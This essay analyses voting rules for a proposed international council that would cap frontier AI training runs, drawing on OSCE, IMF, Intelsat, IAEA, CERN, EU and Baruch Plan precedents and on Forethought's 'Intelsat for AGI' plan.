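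The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995. It now has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and still decides almost everything by consensus, so any one state can block its annual budget. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) describes how the organisation went without an approved budget from 2021 until March 2026, relying on emergency funding one month at a time. States agreed on the 2027 budget more quickly, in November 2026. Russia's envoy said Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters took account of its comments (Mamrov, 2026, *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*).

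A week later, on 4 December, the OSCE's ministers ended a meeting in Lugano without agreeing which country would chair the organisation in 2027. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had openly sought the post, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizazzione* (2026), but none had everyone's support. Switzerland, the current chair, proposed choosing the next three chairs together. Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) quotes the Swiss government as saying that a large majority of states backed this plan, which was not enough. The Swiss official leading the talks warned that without a chair from 1 January, the OSCE's permanent council could not meet or take decisions. *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the talks were to continue in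 Vienna the following week.

Consensus minus one could not prevent either deadlock because it covers only responses to gross violations, and a state that refuses to approve a budget or a chair is using an ordinary right. The rule also sets aside only one state's objection, and in the dispute over the chair, objections came from more than one side. Some Western states questioned Azerbaijan's candidacy on human-rights grounds, according to a Reuters report cited in *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解* (Liu, 2026).

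Even in a case of gross violations, a single other member can protect the accused state by siding with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each other member independently has a 2% chance of doing so. In an organisation of 57, the chance that at least one of the other 56 sides with the accused is 1 − 0.98^56, or about 68%. In a council of five, it is about 8%. Real states don't choose sides independently, and Russia's alliance with Belarus would be enough to protect Russia from suspension. But the rule should generally work better in a small council, as long as the accused has no ally there.

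### Abstaining from a duty and from a danger

Constructive abstention would suit some of an AI council's decisions much better than others. Suppose the five-member council from earlier, in which only A and B can train frontier systems, wants an inspection service costing $100 million a year, split equally at $20 million each. E supports inspections but can't afford its share, so it abstains, and the inspections go ahead with the others paying $25 million each. To discourage states from abstaining just to save money, the council could copy the EU's weapons fund and make E contribute something else of similar value, such as staff.

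A's request to train a model four times larger than the cap allows is different because approving it wouldn't require E to do anything, so exempting E would be worthless. If someone later used the model to create a pandemic, the disease would reach E whether it had voted yes, voted no or abstained. A promise by A not to sell the system in E might protect E from some local harms, such as fraud or job losses, but not from a catastrophe. If E considers the run too dangerous, it has to vote no.

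Constructive abstention would do more harm if the council wanted to lower the cap. Suppose the other four members vote to cut it from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, and B abstains. If B doesn't have to apply the cut, it can keep training at the old limit while A stops, so A would probably refuse to vote for the cut. The duty not to impede the council's action might still require B to refrain from such runs, but then the exemption would have no effect. A council would do better to allow constructive abstention for contributions and services but not for the cap or the inspections that enforce it.

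Security Council practice would be more useful for decisions on the cap. B could abstain, letting A's run proceed without publicly approving a rival's project, and every member would still have to obey the result. The council would also need a minimum number of yes votes, so that a proposal couldn't pass merely because most members abstained. The table compares this practice, using a minimum of three yes votes, to an Article 31 rule that counts only states.

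| Votes on A's request | Article 31 rule | Security Council practice |
|---|---|---|
| E abstains, the others vote yes | Passes | Passes |
| D and E abstain, the others vote yes | Fails | Passes |
| C, D and E abstain, A and B vote yes | Fails | Fails |
| B votes no, the others vote yes | Fails | Fails |

The Article 31 column changes if the council also adopts the EU's population test. Suppose A has 300 million people, B 1.4 billion, C 20 million, D 200 million and E 80 million. C, D and E together have 15% of the population, so the request would pass with only A and B in favour if the other three abstained. States outside the AI industry would have to vote no to have any effect.

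Abstentions can also make approval less informative. Suppose A's proposed run is unsafe, and each of the other four members has an independent 70% chance of noticing and voting no. The chance that nobody votes no is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If D and E abstain without examining the evidence, it rises to 0.3^2, or 9%. The difference would be smaller if all four relied on the same tests, and it would disappear if D and E lacked the expertise to judge the evidence. A council could reduce the problem by giving such states access to independent experts before they vote.

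### Disregarding a builder's objection

Consensus minus one could fix a weakness in the MIRI draft, which lets a country hosting a training run veto an order to pause it. If alarming results appeared during A's run, the other four members could order a pause over A's objection. The Prague Document's version would not cover that order, because it excludes action inside the state's own territory, where the data centre is. The council would need to extend the rule to orders and inspections there, and A might refuse to accept that extension when it joined. The council could also act from outside A's territory, for example by having C stop selling chips to A.

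The rule would mean little in the MIRI draft's council of two. If the council ignored China's objection to pausing a Chinese run, only the United States would have a vote, and the supposed consensus would be one government's opinion of its main rival. China could pause American runs in the same way. This might produce more caution, but it would also give each government an easy way to hold back its competitor. The rule would add little to enforcement, because the draft already allows a member to act against a prohibited project without the council's approval.

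In a larger council, the effect of the rule depends on which state the others override. If E hosted a secret data centre, the other four could cut off its chips and still control nearly all frontier training. If they suspended B, one of the two leading builders, B might expel the council's inspectors, as Yugoslavia sent away the CSCE's observers. The cap would then restrain A but not B, and A would have a strong reason to leave the council.

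The council could avoid some of this danger by ignoring B's vote on the violation while keeping B as a member with all its inspection duties. Kantaria similarly recommends that the OSCE adopt more flexible procedures rather than suspend states, so that it remains a place for dialogue. B might still refuse to comply, but the other members would not have released it from its obligations.

They would also need to agree in advance on who decides whether the exception applies. The UN Charter already requires Security Council members to abstain from certain decisions on disputes they are party to. South Africa invoked this rule in the Namibia case, but the judges replied that it applied only if the Council had first determined that a dispute existed. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation", and no member had asked it to list the matter as a dispute. An AI council could face the same difficulty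 if its members had to agree that B had committed a gross violation before they could disregard B's vote. It could instead suspend B's vote automatically when its inspectors formally found such a violation, but governments would then have more reason to fight over who appoints the inspectors.

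## The case for weighting votes by stake

Supporters of weighted voting argue that a council can control AI only if the states that supply the money, chips and technical ability belong to it, and that those states will join only if their votes reflect what they contribute. In the five-member council, C, D and E could overrule A and B, the only states that train frontier systems, by simple majority if votes were equal. If A and B then left, the cap would apply to almost nobody.

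Powerful states have often avoided bodies that could outvote them. According to Forethought, they expected to lose votes in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, so they made sure its resolutions would not bind them. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority partly because it could not get weighted votes there. Western powers did accept equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade body that preceded the World Trade Organization, because it was mainly a place to negotiate and members could easily leave. An AI council with binding caps would constrain them much more.

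Fairness is another argument for weighting. A cap burdens A and B far more than D and E, which have no frontier companies to restrain. Under equal voting, D and E could impose that burden while bearing little of it. But an unsafe system would endanger every member, so the case for weighting is stronger if stake means what a state contributes or gives up than if it means how much a disaster would harm it.

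### The IMF's 85% rule

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, assigns each of its 191 members a quota that broadly reflects its weight in the world economy. The formula combines national output, openness to trade, the variability of money flowing in and out, and currency reserves. In principles for reform published in April, the IMF (2026) explains that quotas determine how much members must contribute and guide how much they can borrow. They also determine most of a member's votes. The rest are basic votes, which are divided equally among members and make up about 5% of the total.

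Basic votes help small members, so the United States has a slightly smaller share of votes than of quotas. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* puts its current shares at 16.49% of votes and 17.42% of quotas. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022) explains that a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, while major decisions need 70% or 85%. Only the United States can block an 85% decision alone, since the other 190 members together have 83.51% of the votes. Japan and China each have about 6.5% of quotas and would need a third large member, such as Germany, to block one together.

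This veto delayed a reform that the American government supported. In December 2010 the IMF's governors, one from each member, approved a plan to double quotas and move about 6% of quotas and votes to emerging and developing countries. The IMF (2010) announced that governors with 95.32% of the votes backed it. The United States must have been among them, because the other members could not have reached that total. But the reform could not take effect until three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, had also ratified its changes to the IMF's governance. The United States then had 16.74% of the votes, enough to block the reform, and Congress had not approved the plan.

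The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) describes the delay that followed. The Obama administration asked for approval in three successive budgets. In 2014 the Senate's version of an aid bill for Ukraine included IMF funding, but Congress dropped the funding before passing the bill. Some opponents thought the IMF already had enough money, and others doubted that emerging economies shared its values. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) pointed out that the reform would have left the American veto intact. By December 2015 enough other members had ratified the plan that only American approval was missing. Congress gave it that month, and the governance changes took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote.

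A similar delay is under way now. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which can take effect only if members holding 85% of quotas consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reported that 132 members with 72.78% had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States had not, and without it the total would be less than 83% even if every other member consented. In May 2026 the IMF's board moved the deadline to 15 November, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that the US Treasury was still trying to get the increase through Congress a month before that deadline.

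If an AI council's decisions needed ratification, a national legislature could use its country's veto even when the government supported the decision. Governments could avoid this by authorising their delegates in advance to vote on the cap. The IMF has coped with its delays partly by borrowing from members while it waits for their quotas to rise, but a council waiting years for one large member to ratify a lower cap would have no such substitute.

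The IMF's weights have also lagged changes in the world economy. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, and the gap between its shares of output and votes is now the largest of any member's. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the United States has let its own voting share fall to make room for new members while protecting its veto. Many observers think frustration with its voting share helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it has 26.4% of the votes.

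China's behaviour partly supports the case for weighting votes by stake. As a rising power without matching influence, it built a bank where it had more. But it also stayed in the IMF, and it has committed about $63 billion in supplementary funds that bring it no extra votes. States may sometimes accept less influence than their contributions would suggest, at least in a lending organisation.

A country's position in AI can change within a few years, so negotiated weights would soon be out of date, and a state that benefited from them could veto a revision. The council could instead recalculate votes automatically from each state's computing power, but that would reward states for building more of the computing power the cap is supposed to limit. It would be safer to base votes on contributions to the council's own work, such as inspections and safety research.

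### Intelsat's interim and later terms

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under United States control and later gave other members more influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable thinking that people do.

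The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964. Votes depended on estimates of international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and limits on new members' votes guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%.

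The United States could therefore win any majority vote, but fourteen kinds of important decision had a stricter rule. If the members could not agree unanimously, a proposal needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% together, so the United States also needed some European support. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5%, which those three allies could supply. European members could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members settled most questions without a formal vote.

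An AI council could use a falling threshold to keep disputes over its budget from dragging on. If the same rule applied to proposals for larger training runs, A could wait 60 days instead of answering the other members' safety concerns. The council could limit the rule to proposals to lower the cap, so that delay would only make a lower cap easier to pass.

The United States accepted that the first terms would be temporary because it wanted a quick agreement. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted to influence early decisions such as which type of satellite to use. Its allies expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position, so they got a commitment to renegotiate. American negotiators expected the same and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

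The later agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Important decisions on the new board needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40%, the United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors on its side to block the second route.

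A promise to share control later might be worth less with AI than it was with satellites. If the American lead grew, the United States would have less reason to give up votes, and the most dangerous training runs might take place before the new terms began. However, Forethought notes that some allies could ask for more at the start. The United States could build satellites largely by itself, but its AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands.

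Members of ITER, the fusion project, have unequal votes but must agree unanimously on the budget, the Director-General, new members and amendments. On those questions the United States and China, with 9.1% of the votes each, can each block a proposal, as can Europe with 45.6%. These vetoes may have made small voting shares easier for the United States and China to accept.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

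Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies these ideas in a detailed proposal, though it calls the specifics almost certainly wrong. A group of countries would jointly own an AGI project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train any model of their own above 10^27 FLOP.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries that complied with the training limit and did not attack members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

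The plan is meant to be attractive enough for the United States to join. The other founders would share the cost and provide researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead alone. In return for their contributions, they would get some control over a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries a real say in only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States.

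Most decisions would need a simple majority. In the main proposal, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. If all the shares carried votes, the rules would work as follows.

| Decision | Who could pass it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
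| Most decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major decisions, main proposal | The United States and at least five other founders, with two-thirds of all votes in favour | The United States, any four founders, or states with more than a third of the votes |
| Major decisions, draft treaty | The United States and any states with another 14.7% of the votes | The United States, or states with more than a third of the votes |

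The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a major decision, and all other countries combined would have at most 33%, just too little to block one. In the main proposal, the founders' condition would protect America's allies better than their votes would. The four chip-producing founders could stop a major decision by refusing their consent, even though they might have only 7% or 8% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the United States could pass one without them if it found enough support elsewhere. For example, a country that had bought 15% could give the United States its two-thirds majority without any other founder.

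Sales to companies could weaken the allies further. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every decision alone. A treaty could prevent this by restoring the founders' condition or by capping the American share of the available votes.

The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include approving a larger training run or changing the 10^27 FLOP threshold. It covers the choice of company, limits on the AI's goals, the deployment of models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), membership and enforcement, among other things. The list may not be exhaustive, but as written, the United States could approve a larger run or change the threshold with its own 52% of the vote. It could also refuse any other member's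 request to exceed the threshold, because the other members couldn't form a majority without it.

The allies would have some influence over scale-ups through the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for developing more capable systems. This policy would need two-thirds of the votes to pass. It could, for example, forbid a run ten times larger until the developer had passed certain tests. But if the United States broke the policy, enforcing it would be another major decision, which the United States could block.

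Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree. If each government could use the switches alone, New Zealand could interrupt a training run it could not vote down. These safeguards might restrain the United States more than the allies' votes would, if it could not disable them.

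The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but hopes that a single project would be far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down when the risks were greatest. That depends heavily on the United States choosing to slow down, since the other founders could not force it to by voting against larger runs.

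One remedy would be to add larger runs to the list of major decisions, so that any four founders could block one under the main proposal. But this might make the project less attractive to the United States, and Forethought designed it around keeping American control over most decisions. The allies also couldn't rely on fixing the problem later, because the draft treaty requires permanent terms only within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. The interim terms could therefore cover every scale-up on the way to AGI.

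### Votes are not the same as power

A member's share of votes can be very different from its chance of affecting the result. Suppose the five-member council gives A 40 votes, B 25, C 15, and D and E 10 each, and requires 70 to raise the cap. A can block any increase alone, because the other four have only 60 votes between them. If only B objects, the increase still passes with 75.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning combinations of yes votes in which that member is decisive, meaning the proposal would fail if that member switched to no. Here, eight combinations reach 70. A is decisive in all eight and B in six. C is decisive in two, once when it votes with A and B and once when it votes with A, D and E. D and E are also decisive in two each. Each member's share of power is its count divided by the total of 20.

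| Member | Votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 25 | 6 | 30% |
| C | 15 | 2 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| E | 10 | 2 | 10% |

C has 50% more votes than D but no more power. If C had joined the council and promised to restrict chip exports in return for those extra votes, it would have made a bad bargain. Raising the requirement to 80 votes would help C, whose Banzhaf share would double to 20%. It would also give B a veto and reduce D's and E's shares to about 7% each. Governments negotiating over weights would therefore need to settle the required majority at the same time.

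In extreme cases, a state's vote can never affect the outcome. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. When members decided by qualified majority, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because every other member had an even number of votes, their votes in favour could total 10 or 12 but never 11, so Luxembourg's vote could not change the result.

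The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a council that includes rivals. If B opposed every run that A proposed, A would need C, D and E to reach 70, so any of those three could block the run. B would be worse off if A opposed its runs, because it could never win approval, even with everyone else's support. A state deciding whether to join would need to consider its likely allies as well as its share of the votes.

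A state's Banzhaf share can also rise when it loses its veto. If the same council needed only 51 votes, A's share would rise from 40% to 50%, because A could pass proposals with fewer partners. But the other four could then raise the cap with their combined 60 votes, even if A considered the run dangerous. A government in A's position that was mainly worried about unsafe scale-ups would prefer the 70-vote rule, even though its Banzhaf share would be lower.

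### Who is left out

The main objection to weighted voting is that it lets a few rich countries decide for everyone else. Forethought admits that the founding group it proposes would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It replies that this may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI, if the alternative is one country making all the decisions. The plan would also give countries outside the group a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, provided they followed the rules.

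If that is the alternative, limited influence for America's allies is better than none. But the reply is less convincing for scale-up decisions, because even under the plan the United States could approve larger runs alone. The allies would gain a say over the scaling policy and some physical safeguards, while most other countries would gain mainly material benefits.

Excluding countries could also make the council less effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report on China, developing countries may be less willing to follow the IMF's advice if they think Western states dominate the fund. Forethought's survey lists weaker compliance as a general disadvantage of weighted voting. An AI council would need cooperation from countries with few votes, since any of them might host a hidden data centre.

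A council could reduce the imbalance without returning to equal votes. The World Bank's investment-insurance agency, for example, gives developing and developed countries equal voting power as groups, though members of each group still have different numbers of votes. An AI council could similarly allocate half its votes by contribution and half by population. This would give weight to both the states that make the cap enforceable and the people an unsafe system could harm, although A and B might consider it too large a concession to make in return for joining.

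China is a harder problem for the Forethought plan. China could join only as a non-founder, and even if it bought the entire 23% available to later investors, it couldn't block a major decision alone. If powerful states join only when their influence would match their power, China would probably refuse. Forethought expects that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

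Giving two rivals equal weight would solve this but could leave the other states with no influence. Suppose A and B have 35 votes each and C, D and E have 10 each. If a scale-up needs 70 votes, A and B can each veto it, and together they can approve it without the others. C, D and E hold 30% of the votes between them, but their Banzhaf shares are zero. Requiring 80 votes would preserve both vetoes and make A and B win the support of at least one other state.

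## The case for a qualified majority of states

Most of the arrangements described so far let at least one government stop all the others. Under a qualified majority of states, each member has one vote and a proposal passes with, for example, two-thirds or four-fifths of the votes, so no government alone can block a decision or force one through.

Supporters argue that a qualified majority stops any single state from overriding the others, whether it wants a higher cap or a lower one. In the five-member council, a four-of-five rule keeps B from blocking A's run on its own. If the same rule applied to lowering the cap, A couldn't keep the cap too high when the other four wanted to lower it. In a larger council, a qualified majority would also remove the power that the MIRI draft gives the United States and China to end an emergency limit.

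Unanimity is more likely to block a safe scale-up as the council grows. Suppose a scale-up is safe but each government independently has a 5% chance of objecting for reasons of its own. Under unanimity, a council of five would approve it about 77% of the time, and a council of 30 only 21% of the time. If the larger council required two-thirds of the votes, blocking the scale-up would take 11 objections, which would almost never happen. Real governments influence one another, so many of them would object at once more often than this calculation implies. But a state that held out for a favour would still have less bargaining power than under unanimity, because another state's vote could replace its own.

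The other argument is that states without frontier programmes share the risk and so should have a real say in it. Under a four-of-five rule, A and B can't approve a larger run without two of C, D and E, whereas under Forethought's plan the United States could approve one with its own votes. India made a similar argument in 1956, when twelve governments were drafting the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts the Indian delegate's warning that if a few industrial countries dominated the agency's board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. A larger group may also judge the evidence better than one government, provided its members don't all rely on the same tests.

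### The IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Under Article VI of the IAEAStat­ute, the outgoing Board each year chooses the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced state, which brings the designated seats to 13. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms and must spread them among the regions. Five go to Latin America, for example, and at least four to Africa. The leading nuclear states can therefore keep their seats year after year, while the others take turns.

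Each Board member has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting, but setting the size of the budget and choosing the Director General need two-thirds, according to Forethought. Abstentions don't count, and only two-thirds of the members have to attend, so if 24 members came and all of them voted, 13 votes would be enough to decide most questions. An AI council that copied this rule could approve a scale-up with little more than a third of its members in favour.

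No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board, even when the Board is investigating that state. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a violation has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as it has done with Iran. An accused state with a seat on the Board can vote against the finding, but neither it nor an ally can block the finding alone. Under the CSCE's consensus-minus-one rule, by contrast, a single ally could protect the accused.

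However, the Board doesn't license national nuclear programmes. Article XI lets it approve a project only when a member asks the IAEA for help, such as materials or equipment. A state that can build a reactor with its own resources doesn't need the Board's permission. An AI council with the same powers could report that A had broken an agreed cap, but couldn't decide whether to let A exceed it.

The Board also has few ways to punish a state. It can cut off the IAEA's assistance and call for the return of materials. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council decides on stronger measures, such as binding sanctions. A majority of the Board can establish that a state has broken the rules, but one permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against it.

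The Board's early history shows that majority voting can repeatedly leave out the same states. In 1957 the General Conference could give three of the elected seats to any region. Some governments thought they had an informal agreement that one would go to Africa and the Middle East, but the region's candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the Conference voted to add two elected seats and guarantee the region three in all, but the guarantee did not take effect until 1963. The Conference elected no African candidate in 1961 or 1962. In the meantime, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, an arrangement that a few of its members called "second-class membership".

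According to Mayhew, the Soviet Union made a broader complaint in 1961 about the "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. It argued that socialist, capitalist and neutral countries should each have a third of the seats. A permanent minority gains little from a rule that no state can block alone, because it expects to lose most votes. An AI council could have the same problem if its members divided into American and Chinese camps of unequal size.

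High thresholds can also make an organisation hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. The agency's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains that the change takes effect only after two-thirds of all members accept it. No state could veto the amendment, but by September 2026 too few members had accepted it.

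### The CERN Council

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses qualified majorities to decide whether to build larger machines. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971), each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, although richer states pay more. The majority required depends on the type of decision.

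| CERN Council decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Most questions | More than half of the members voting |
| The budget for each programme | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| The scale of members' contributions | Two-thirds of all members |
| Approving or changing a programme | Two-thirds of all members, and two-thirds of those taking part in it |
| Changing a spending limit already set for a programme | The same, with no participant voting against |
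| Admitting a new state | All members |

When a decision needs votes from two-thirds of all members, staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. This makes it harder for a small group to approve an expensive project while the others hesitate.

The participants also have some protection from states that would not be paying. Suppose CERN has 24 members and 12 take part in a programme to run an accelerator. The other 12 and four of the participants vote to change the programme. Their 16 votes are two-thirds of the membership, but the proposal fails because it also needs votes from at least eight of the 12 participants.

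States can decline to fund an expansion too. The original convention, which the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1953) printed, required two-thirds of all members to approve any supplementary programme, meaning work beyond the basic programme. The 1971 version makes the choice explicit. Each state must take part in at least one programme that belongs to the basic programme, but it pays only for those it joins. A two-thirds majority could therefore approve an accelerator of about 300 gigaelectronvolts, when the existing one was designed for energies above ten, without sending the bill to a state that had decided not to take part. (The Council approved the Large Hadron Collider under this convention in 1994, after hard bargaining over the cost.)

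CERN also gives its largest contributors some extra influence in its Finance Committee. Many of the committee's decisions need the support of states that provide 51% of the contributions, as well as the usual majority of members. This prevents small states from committing the large ones to spending just by outnumbering them, without letting any single state block a decision unless it pays nearly half the budget.

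Like constructive abstention, CERN's opt-out would suit an AI council's joint services, such as safety research, but not its decisions on the cap. The separate majority of participants would be more useful for those decisions. The council could treat as participants the states where companies carry out frontier training.

### The European Union's double test

The Council of the EU, where a minister represents each government, takes into account both the number of states in favour and their populations. According to Forethought, a qualified majority normally needs at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 55% threshold rises to 72% for some proposals, mainly those that don't come from the European Commission. With 27 members, 55% means 15 states and 72% means 20.

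The EU's 15 smallest members can meet the first test, but they have only about 14% of the population, so they can't outvote the rest. The six largest have about 70% of the population but are nine states short. A proposal therefore needs support from both large and small countries. Both tests count the whole membership, so abstaining makes a proposal harder to pass, unlike on the IAEA Board.

Any thirteen states can block a proposal, whatever their population. A smaller group can block one if it has more than 35% of the population, but Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy have almost half the EU's people, yet they can't block a proposal without a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta. This requirement keeps two or three large countries from controlling the Council through their vetoes.

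But population would be a poor measure of size for an AI council. By the populations given earlier, the council's five states have two billion people, of whom 1.4 billion live in B and 300 million in A. Under the EU's percentages, a proposal would need support from at least three states with at least 1.3 billion people between them.

| Votes on a proposal | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
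|---|---|---|---|
| A and B yes, the others no | 2 | 85% | Fails |
| A, B and C yes, D and E no | 3 | 86% | Passes |
| A no, the others yes | 4 | 85% | Passes |
| B no, the others yes | 4 | 30% | Fails |

B can block any change alone because it has 70% of the population, while A, which also trains frontier systems, can't. If the council required every blocking minority to include two states, B would need a partner, but A would still be easier to outvote. A population test would create the same problem in the real world. China and India each have about a sixth of the world's population and the United States has about 4%, so the country with the leading AI companies would get very little protection. A council that wanted builders to respect its decisions would need to measure size by something closer to frontier computing power.

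### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed removing the great powers' veto over punishments for breaking an agreement on nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly had set up a commission of twelve countries in January to plan the international control of atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, produced by American officials, had already proposed international management of the most dangerous nuclear work. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the Americans distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, added enforcement to the American proposal.

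Baruch presented the proposal on 14 June 1946, in a speech now published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and it would license and inspect the rest. Possessing a bomb or running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

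Baruch argued that the plan needed reliable punishment because a country would not give up a winning weapon in return for words alone. But any permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment, so Baruch told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". There would also be little time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch said he objected to the veto only on atomic energy.

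The Soviet Union countered on 19 June with a draft convention to prohibit nuclear weapons. The two governments disagreed about the order of events as well as the veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, which meant the United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure that others would not cheat. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb.

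Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, defended the veto as the basis of the Security Council's work. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable, records his argument that dropping the veto for atomic energy would amount to revising the Charter. Only Poland regularly sided with the Soviet Union in the commission. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet diplomat, later objected that the United States would dominate the proposed authority through a voting majority it could always count on.

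The disagreement over voting was narrower than this suggests. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a New York Herald Tribune report, quotes Gromyko as accepting that inspection bodies should decide "by majority in appropriate cases". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already agreed that the veto should not apply to their daily work. Both sides were therefore willing to let a majority run inspections, but they disagreed over punishment.

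Some American allies thought Baruch was pressing the point too hard. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with the American position, and that only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate showdown. At Canada's suggestion, a committee reworded the report but left the veto to the full commission. On 30 December the Netherlands suggested a separate vote on the veto, then dropped the idea. The commission adopted the whole report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

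The commission could only make recommendations, so its proposals had to go to the Security Council, where the veto applied. In June 1948 the US State Department (1948) instructed its delegation to seek approval for the commission's three reports. It didn't expect the Soviet Union to agree, and it wanted the debate to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. On 22 June nine members voted for the resolution and two, the Soviet Union and Ukraine, voted against, but the Soviet veto defeated it. The Council then sent the reports to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the majority's plan that November by 40 votes to 6, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

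A compromise on the veto may not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much less ambitious than the plan. Its members vote by majority on violations, while the great powers can veto sanctions, which is close to what Gromyko had been willing to accept.

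### Outvoting a state that can ignore the result

The main objection to a qualified majority is that it may vote to bind a state that can ignore the vote. Large majorities at the UN supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union built its bomb anyway. Even without a veto, the other countries would have had to force a great power to stop. An AI council would face the same problem if four members voted to lower the cap and B kept training at the old limit. The IAEA Statute partly allows for this problem. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds have accepted it, but a state unwilling to accept it may leave.

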